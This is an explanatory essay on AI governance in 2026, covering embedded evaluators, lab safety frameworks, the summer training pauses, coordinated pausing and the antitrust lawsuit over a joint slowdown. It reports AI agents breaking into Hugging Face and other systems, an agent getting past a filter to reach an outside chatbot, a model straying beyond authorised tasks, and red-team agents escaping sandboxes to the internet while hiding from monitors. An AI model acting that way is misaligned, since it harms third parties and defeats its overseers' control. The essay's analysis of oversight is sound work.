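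Apollo's four-month assignment looks closest to the lower end of this scale. METR's position at Anthropic may last longer and covers more of the company, but it is far from the highest level because the team relies on systems and records that Anthropic controls. METR would have trouble proving that Anthropic had no undisclosed models. Publishing an audit's level would let customers and officials judge how much to trust it.

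State laws require little outside evaluation so far. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required yearly independent audits of the developers of the largest models, but the governor vetoed it. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments. Illinois will begin its audits in 2028, but a lab could pass by following its own safety plan, even if that plan is weak.

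### Bank examiners have more power

Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the examiners American regulators station inside the largest banks. Both work in the company's offices and see its internal records. But a bank can't refuse to let its examiners in. Federal examiners can look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its staff under oath. If they find dangerous practices, their agency can order the bank to stop, fine it or remove its executives.

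Bank examiners also keep their reports confidential, but their agency can act on findings the public never sees. METR can't order Anthropic to do anything, so its influence comes mostly from what it publishes and from Anthropic's willingness to listen. Redactions therefore weaken METR much more than secrecy weakens a bank examiner.

Even examiners with these powers can fail. In 2012, about 65 of them worked at JPMorgan Chase, but they didn't prevent a group of its traders from losing more than $6 billion. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from Federal Reserve supervisors. The Fed's own review found that the supervisors had identified problems but had not done enough to make the bank fix them.

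Anthropic itself decides what to do about METR's findings. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the assessment as her colleagues' work, read it alongside Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. She thought the company had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of its research. Her view does not bind Anthropic, and McCandlish said the company would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it thought it stood against the policy.

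## What happens when a check says stop?

An evaluator inside an AI lab can find a serious problem, but the lab's managers decide whether to stop work. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training and testing, and most of it had restarted by October. The heads of several labs also said they wanted to slow down together, but a joint slowdown is harder to arrange than a pause at one lab and may be illegal in the United States.

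### Promises made in advance

A lab that publishes a safety framework makes promises before it knows how hard they will be to keep. Anthropic published one of the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy borrowed the idea of safety levels from laboratories that handle pathogens. If a model crossed a capability threshold, for example by being able to give real help to someone making a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have matching safeguards ready. If they weren't ready, Anthropic had promised to pause training or delay the model's release until they were.

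Outsiders can check a promise like this more easily than a general promise to be careful. But the lab chooses the threshold, runs the tests, judges whether its safeguards are good enough, and can change the rules. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after finding that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the framework's highest threshold for hacking ability.

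Crossing that threshold did not delay Astra's release for long. OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra was its first "Critical" model for hacking, and two days later began releasing it to selected organisations, reserving the full hacking abilities for a small group of testers. This was consistent with the framework, which requires safeguards at the "Critical" level but doesn't forbid a release. A developer who thinks nobody should have such a model yet would need a rule that forbids releasing it.

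### Weaker safeguards when a rival has them

Some frameworks let a lab lower its safeguards because of what a competitor has done. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) counted 13 organisations with published frameworks in October 2025. At least six of them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, referred in some way to the risk their models added compared with competitors' models.

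The reasoning is that if a rival already sells a model that explains how to make a dangerous virus, a more careful lab prevents little harm by refusing to explain it. Anyone it refuses can ask the rival instead, and the careful lab loses customers.

Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its own restrictions only in an extreme emergency and in consultation with governments. In October 2024, it widened the exception to cover cases where another developer had passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would then press the US government to regulate. OpenAI added its own exception in April 2025 with more conditions, requiring it to announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and judge that the overall risk of severe harm would not rise meaningfully.

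Williams and colleagues doubt that labs can make these judgements well. A lab often can't see a competitor's safeguards, and it may rely on public claims that exaggerate what the competitor's model can do. Small errors could also add up. Suppose two labs start with equally strong safeguards, then take turns underestimating each other's by 10 per cent and weakening their own to match. After seven changes, less than half of the original protection is left, although neither lab meant to be less careful than the other.

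The argument is also stronger for some dangers than for others. A terrorist may need only one unsafe model, but bad medical advice harms more people as more of them use unsafe models, so a second lab that drops its safeguards adds to that harm. Williams and colleagues point out that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules on the grounds that a competitor had killed more passengers.

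### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic went further in version 3 of its policy, effective 24 February 2026, by dropping its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor and Transformer reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies more on published plans for improving safety and on regular risk reports, such as those METR has reviewed.

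Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. The race models support part of this argument. But they also suggest that a close rival tempts a lab to cut precautions, and Anthropic removed the pledge that covered that situation. Anthropic also decides for itself how large its lead is.

### The pauses of July to September 2026

Both labs nevertheless stopped some work that summer without a comfortable lead. The table combines the labs' own statements with press reports.

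| Lab and date | Trigger | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from late July | The Hugging Face attack | Research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code | Not clear |
| OpenAI, announced 7 August | Signs that Astra might be a "Critical" hacking risk | Internal work on Astra without stronger controls | Not clear; release began on 3 September |
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | The attack and the concern about Astra | Reinforcement learning on its newest models meant for release | Two weeks |
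| OpenAI, August | The same two concerns | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, by 31 August | Followed its discovery of break-ins by its own models | Outside hacking tests and riskier reinforcement learning tasks | Several weeks for the training tasks; unclear for the tests |
| OpenAI, 20 September | A research model got onto the internet | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models | 11 days |
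| OpenAI, reported 28 September | GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably keep to its authorised tasks in internal tests | Its public release, planned for October | No new date reported |

These pauses were real but limited. In August, OpenAI wrote that stricter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". But Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs and tests continued during the August hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* adds that OpenAI used the smaller runs to gather evidence about its models' alignment before starting the largest one. That order is sensible and close to what Bostrom's watchdog would have asked for.

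### Who said stop?

Each lab made its own decision to pause. No rival, outside evaluator or official appears to have ordered any of the pauses, and none had the power to. But outsiders supplied some of the information that led to them.

Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that someone had attacked it, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI's staff had seen earlier warnings but had let the test continue, and the lab linked the attack to its agents only after the victim's report. OpenAI's disclosure then led Anthropic to find break-ins by its own models.

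METR and Redwood Research began work inside OpenAI on 21 July, after the attack had come to light. They published their findings about it on 26 August, after the two-week pause had ended. Their work may have affected which weaknesses OpenAI fixed, but it can't have been the original reason for the pause.

OpenAI noticed the September problem itself. An agent in a training run got past a filter and asked an outside chatbot questions, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused much more. The Associated Press linked the wider pause to reports that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites over the summer, so public pressure may have contributed to it.

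OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best example here of a check that worked before release. OpenAI gave up a planned launch after its own tests found a problem. In its account of 18 November, it repeated that it had held the model back. Its staff had access to the unreleased model and its managers had authority over the launch, an advantage that no rival or embedded evaluator currently has.

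### Who decides when to start again?

OpenAI used the September pause to attack its own defences, setting teams of agents to break out of their closed environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. Brotli's developers had fixed the cause in February without realising that it was a security problem, but had not released a new version, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

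OpenAI fixed the flaws and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It also moved training into offline environments, which it describes in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. It resumed training on 1 October and announced this on 23 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that would take more effort to exploit.

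Outsiders can't easily judge whether the eleven-day pause was long enough. It may have been enough time to repair a handful of programs and cut a network connection, but it was probably too short to answer the alignment question of why a model kept trying to get past its limits. An offline environment contains a model but doesn't change what it would do if it got out.

OpenAI had come close to accepting a stricter rule. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published three days before training resumed, said that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any advanced reinforcement learning run continues, but called a full safety case something to work towards. No outside body had to approve the restart, so OpenAI decided both when to stop and when it had done enough to resume. The bird flu researchers had been in the same position when they ended their pause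 in 2013.

### Pausing together

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, then both at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group, worked out how several labs might stop at once. Their 2023 paper, *Coordinated Pausing*, has five steps:

1. Developers, or auditors working with them, test models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
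3. The developer tells the other developers, and they pause related work too.
4. They analyse the dangerous capability and put precautions in place.
5. Each developer resumes only when it meets agreed safety conditions.

The pause covers only related work. If a model turned out to be very good at designing pathogens, labs might stop training that improved its biology skills but keep working on translation. Step five also addresses in advance when to restart, which OpenAI decided alone in September.

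Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to run the scheme. Labs could pause voluntarily, with public pressure as the only enforcement. They could sign an agreement to pause. They could all hire one auditor and promise to stop if any of their models failed its tests. Or a law could require both the tests and the pause.

If this scheme had applied in July 2026, the Hugging Face attack would have led other labs to stop similar tests until they had checked their own environments. Anthropic might then have looked for its break-ins under an agreed rule instead of on its own initiative. But under a shared pause, a lab that tests thoroughly and reports the results honestly may halt its competitors' tests as well as its own, and they might pressure it to test less. An independent auditor would reduce this problem.

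Alaga and Schuett thought the scheme promising but saw several obstacles, above all antitrust law, the American rules that protect competition.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026, "We Must Pace the Frontier", starts from a similar problem but argues that development in general should slow down, though not stop, whether or not a particular model has failed a test. His two main reasons were that labs were using AI to build better AI faster than safety research could keep up, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown existing safeguards to be inadequate. He warned that swarms of rogue agents could take over the internet in as little as six months, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

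His first step was for labs to admit embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. The second was for labs in democratic countries to agree on common standards and limits. Holland & Knight explain that this could mean checkpoints. For example, a model that could autonomously break into computer systems at a certain success rate would have to pass particular alignment tests before its developer trained it further or released it. The labs might also limit their computing power, the kinds of training runs they do, or their use of AI to improve AI.

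The third step would extend the limits to other governments, including undemocratic ones, with inspections to check that everyone complied. Amodei considered this the hardest part.

The first step has begun at both labs, though OpenAI's terms are narrower than Altman had promised. The second step would need a pacing agreement, in which labs limit how fast they develop capabilities. As of December 2026, no lab appears to have accepted a numerical limit under such an agreement, and no international limit appears to exist.

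### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that restrain trade, and courts have long read it as banning only unreasonable ones. Courts condemn some kinds automatically, so if three oil companies agree to produce less to raise prices, a court will not consider their reasons. In most other cases, judges apply the "rule of reason" and weigh the agreement's harm to competition against its benefits. A private plaintiff who wins can collect three times the damages, which gives customers and their lawyers a strong incentive to sue.

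A court might see a pacing agreement as an agreement to limit output. Customers pay labs for access to models partly because the models keep improving. If four labs agree to improve them more slowly, the court might decide that customers are getting less for the same price.

The labs could try to rely on the ancillary restraints doctrine, which lets competitors accept a limit on competition if it supports a legitimate joint project and is reasonably necessary for it. For instance, a baker who sells her shop can promise not to open another across the street, because without that promise nobody would pay much for the shop. Courts judge such limits under the rule of reason. Two labs that built a shared testing centre might similarly agree not to release the models being tested until the tests were over.

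A general slowdown fits this doctrine badly because it may not support any joint project beyond the limit on competition itself. The labs could argue that the joint project is safety, but the Supreme Court rejected a very similar argument in 1978.

### The engineers who banned competitive bidding

The case, *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, concerned the same society whose code requires engineers to put public safety first. At the time, its code also banned competitive bidding, so members could not discuss their fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that competition on price would push engineers to do cheap, careless work, and that people would die in unsafe buildings.

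The Court didn't decide whether this was true. It held that the society could not defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself was harmful, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. The Court added that an exception for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Act. If competition endangers the public in some industry, Congress can regulate that industry.

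AI labs that want a pacing agreement argue, much as the engineers did, that competition is pushing them to neglect safety. They could point out that the engineers banned bidding on every project, safe or not, while a pacing agreement might cover only a few dangerous capabilities. They could also argue that a common safety standard makes their product better, a benefit to customers that judges can weigh. But the size of the danger probably wouldn't help them in court, because the ruling leaves that question to Congress.

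### Sharing a test or agreeing a date

Labs have much more freedom to share safety information. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which both enforce antitrust law, said that companies were unlikely to get into trouble for exchanging technical warnings about cyberattacks. An analysis on Mondaq suggests applying this approach to AI, but only up to a point. Unlike a warning about a software flaw, a discussion of when to release a model gives competitors information about prices, costs or plans.

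The risks below are rough judgements, since no court has ruled on any of these arrangements for AI.

| What the labs agree to do | Likely legal risk |
|---|---|
| Warn one another about a new way to bypass safeguards | Low |
| Run the same safety test and publish the results, with each lab deciding alone what to do about them | Fairly low |
| Release no model that fails the test | Uncertain; a court would probably ask whether the rule is necessary and fair to newcomers |
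| Release nothing new before an agreed date | High |
| Limit everyone's computing power | High |

Agreements between labs to stop when a check finds a problem therefore carry more legal risk than the checks themselves. Each lab may still stop on its own, or because a rival has publicly stopped, since copying a competitor is not by itself an agreement.

### The lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's renamed AI lab. They hope to represent paying subscribers across the country. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of subscriptions. They argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". Their argument closely follows the 1978 ruling.

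The plaintiffs' main evidence is that Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with Amodei on the day he published. They also cite the July staff letter, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026). They object to rivals slowing down together, but accept that a company may slow down alone or ask the government for regulation or an exemption.

The companies can reply that agreeing with an essay isn't the same as agreeing to a plan. In his post, Altman wrote "we need to pace the frontier", but he promised only to admit outside evaluators. Courts expect plaintiffs to point to facts that suggest an actual agreement, not just similar behaviour. But courts have sometimes inferred an agreement when one company publicly invited its competitors to act together and they went along.

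The plaintiffs may also struggle to show that anyone slowed down, because METR found that Anthropic's progress had sped up. They could argue that progress would have been even faster without a deal, but much of the evidence they would need is in the part of METR's report that Anthropic redacted. A lawsuit could force the labs to hand over documents that outside evaluators have not been allowed to publish.

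SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoked arbitration, which would move the dispute out of court. The plaintiffs opposed this (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). In mid-November the judge refused to separate SpaceXAI from the other companies (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). No court appears to have decided by December whether the companies made an illegal agreement.

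### The labs ask for an exemption

Amodei had expected trouble with the law, and in his essay he asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". But Altman said OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that by early October, AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broader exemption that would let them slow down together.

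Officials were unenthusiastic. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from competition. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law was flexible enough but said any lab with a concern would get a meeting. Their predecessors under Biden, Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, also opposed special treatment. President Trump dismissed the underlying fear, that AI could destroy humanity, as "a HOAX", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

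The critics in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) call the request "a ruse". Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted clearer guidance. One thought the 1978 case might prevent officials from weighing safety against competition at all.

The labs have several options short of an exemption:

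- The Justice Department can issue a business review letter, in which it says whether it currently intends to challenge a plan that a company has described to it. The FTC can give a similar advisory opinion.
- Both agencies can publish guidance. They were already revising their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in July, according to U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and the Justice Department has reportedly considered guidance on AI safety.
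- Labs that carry out joint research can register it under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which limits damages to the actual loss. This would suit a shared testing project much better than a promise not to do research.
- Under the Defense Production Act, the government can sponsor a voluntary agreement between competitors for national defence and give them a defence against antitrust claims. It used this power during the COVID-19 pandemic to coordinate medical supplies.

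Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* likewise argues that labs have more room to cooperate than the waiver debate suggests. But a serious weakness of guidance and review letters is that they tell a company what federal officials plan to do without stopping a subscriber or a state from suing. The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection, but an administration that calls the danger a hoax is unlikely to use it for a slowdown.

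As of December 2026, neither Congress nor the agencies appear to have approved a joint slowdown by any of these routes. The White House Accord of September covers audits and internal controls but doesn't set a pace for development. Congress could also avoid the antitrust problem by ordering the pause itself, since a company that obeys a law isn't making an agreement with its rivals.

### Would a slower pace protect the leaders?

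Ferguson's suspicion has some precedent. In the 1970s, a small company called Hydrolevel sold a device that shut off a boiler when its water ran low. An executive at a larger competitor helped write an inquiry to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, which set the safety code for boilers. He also sat on the committee that handled such questions. The reply suggested that devices like Hydrolevel's did not meet the code, and the competitor's salesmen showed it to customers. In 1982, the Supreme Court held the society liable for the harm to competition.

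Leading AI labs could misuse a safety standard in the same way, by writing tests that suit their own models or by demanding paperwork that only large companies can afford. A slowdown could also be profitable in itself, because each lab would earn money from a model for longer before spending billions to replace it.

But a limit that applies only to the most powerful models would restrain the leaders first. Smaller developers could keep improving until they reached the limit, so the leaders would lose some of their advantage. An agreement could further reduce the risk of leaders excluding newcomers by letting any developer take the tests, publishing the criteria and giving the decision to someone the leaders don't employ. It could also expire on a fixed date. These terms wouldn't guarantee a fair outcome, but they would give a newcomer grounds to object if the leaders tried to exclude it.

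### Could anyone check that the labs had slowed down?

The answer depends on what the labs agree to limit. Computing power is the easiest to measure. The amount a training run uses is roughly the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each chip, the share of that speed the lab achieves, and the length of the run. A lab with 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40 per cent of that speed, would take about 29 days to reach 10²⁶ operations. California's SB 53 counts a model trained with more than that as a frontier model. A reviewer with access to the data centre's records could confirm the amount used. Someone who could see only the data centre's electricity use might still notice that it was busy.

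A lab could get around such a limit, however, by finding a training method that needs half as many operations, or by hiding some of the training among the work its chips do for customers. Reviewers would need access to the training code to check what kind of run the lab had done.

Limits on how much AI helps to build AI would be hardest to check. METR worked for 11 weeks with unusually good access, yet its estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic still ranged from 1.5 to 2.8 times the earlier pace. If the labs had agreed to go no more than twice as fast as before, METR could not have said whether Anthropic was keeping the agreement. Fudenberg and Koh's model also suggests that at intermediate levels of risk, a slow check may be too late to keep labs from racing.

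This is a good argument for starting with computing power and for being modest about what an agreement can achieve, but it doesn't show that labs would cheat whenever they could. Many employees would know about a large secret run, and some have shown they are willing to speak out. However, California law protects only some people who report a danger, and it may not cover reports of a broken promise between companies.

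### Labs that stay out

A lab that refuses to join can keep going at full speed while its competitors hold back. Meta stayed out of the Paris declaration, and Amodei's second step would not include Chinese labs.

How much this matters depends on how far ahead the members are. If they are six months ahead of everyone else, they could stop completely for six months before the others caught up, or work at half speed for a year, making six months' worth of ordinary progress. Either way, they gain six extra months for safety research. Under these assumptions, the group can't gain more time than its lead, however gently it slows down.

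The outsiders may also slow down, though. If they have been learning from the leaders' published methods or training on the outputs of the leaders' models, a slowdown among the leaders will slow them too, and the lead will last longer. An accident could also hurt a lab outside the agreement, so if the danger became clear enough, that lab might hold back out of self-interest, as firms do in the high-risk zone of Fudenberg and Koh's model.

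China has its own reasons to distrust the plan. Tom's Hardware reports that Amodei wrote openly that he wanted to slow China's progress and widen the American lead. *China Daily*, a state newspaper, compared the proposal to a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list, and said a global framework "that excludes China is not quite global". Amodei's third step would bring in undemocratic governments, so the complaint is not entirely fair. But it is reasonable to ask why Chinese labs would accept limits that Americans had designed partly to keep them behind.

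Supporters of pacing can reply that American labs don't need China's agreement to use their lead to slow down. If safety researchers needed only a few more months, an agreement among the leading American labs might give them enough time. If they needed several years, the labs would have to bring China into the agreement before their lead ran out, and presenting the plan as a way to stay ahead of China would make that harder.
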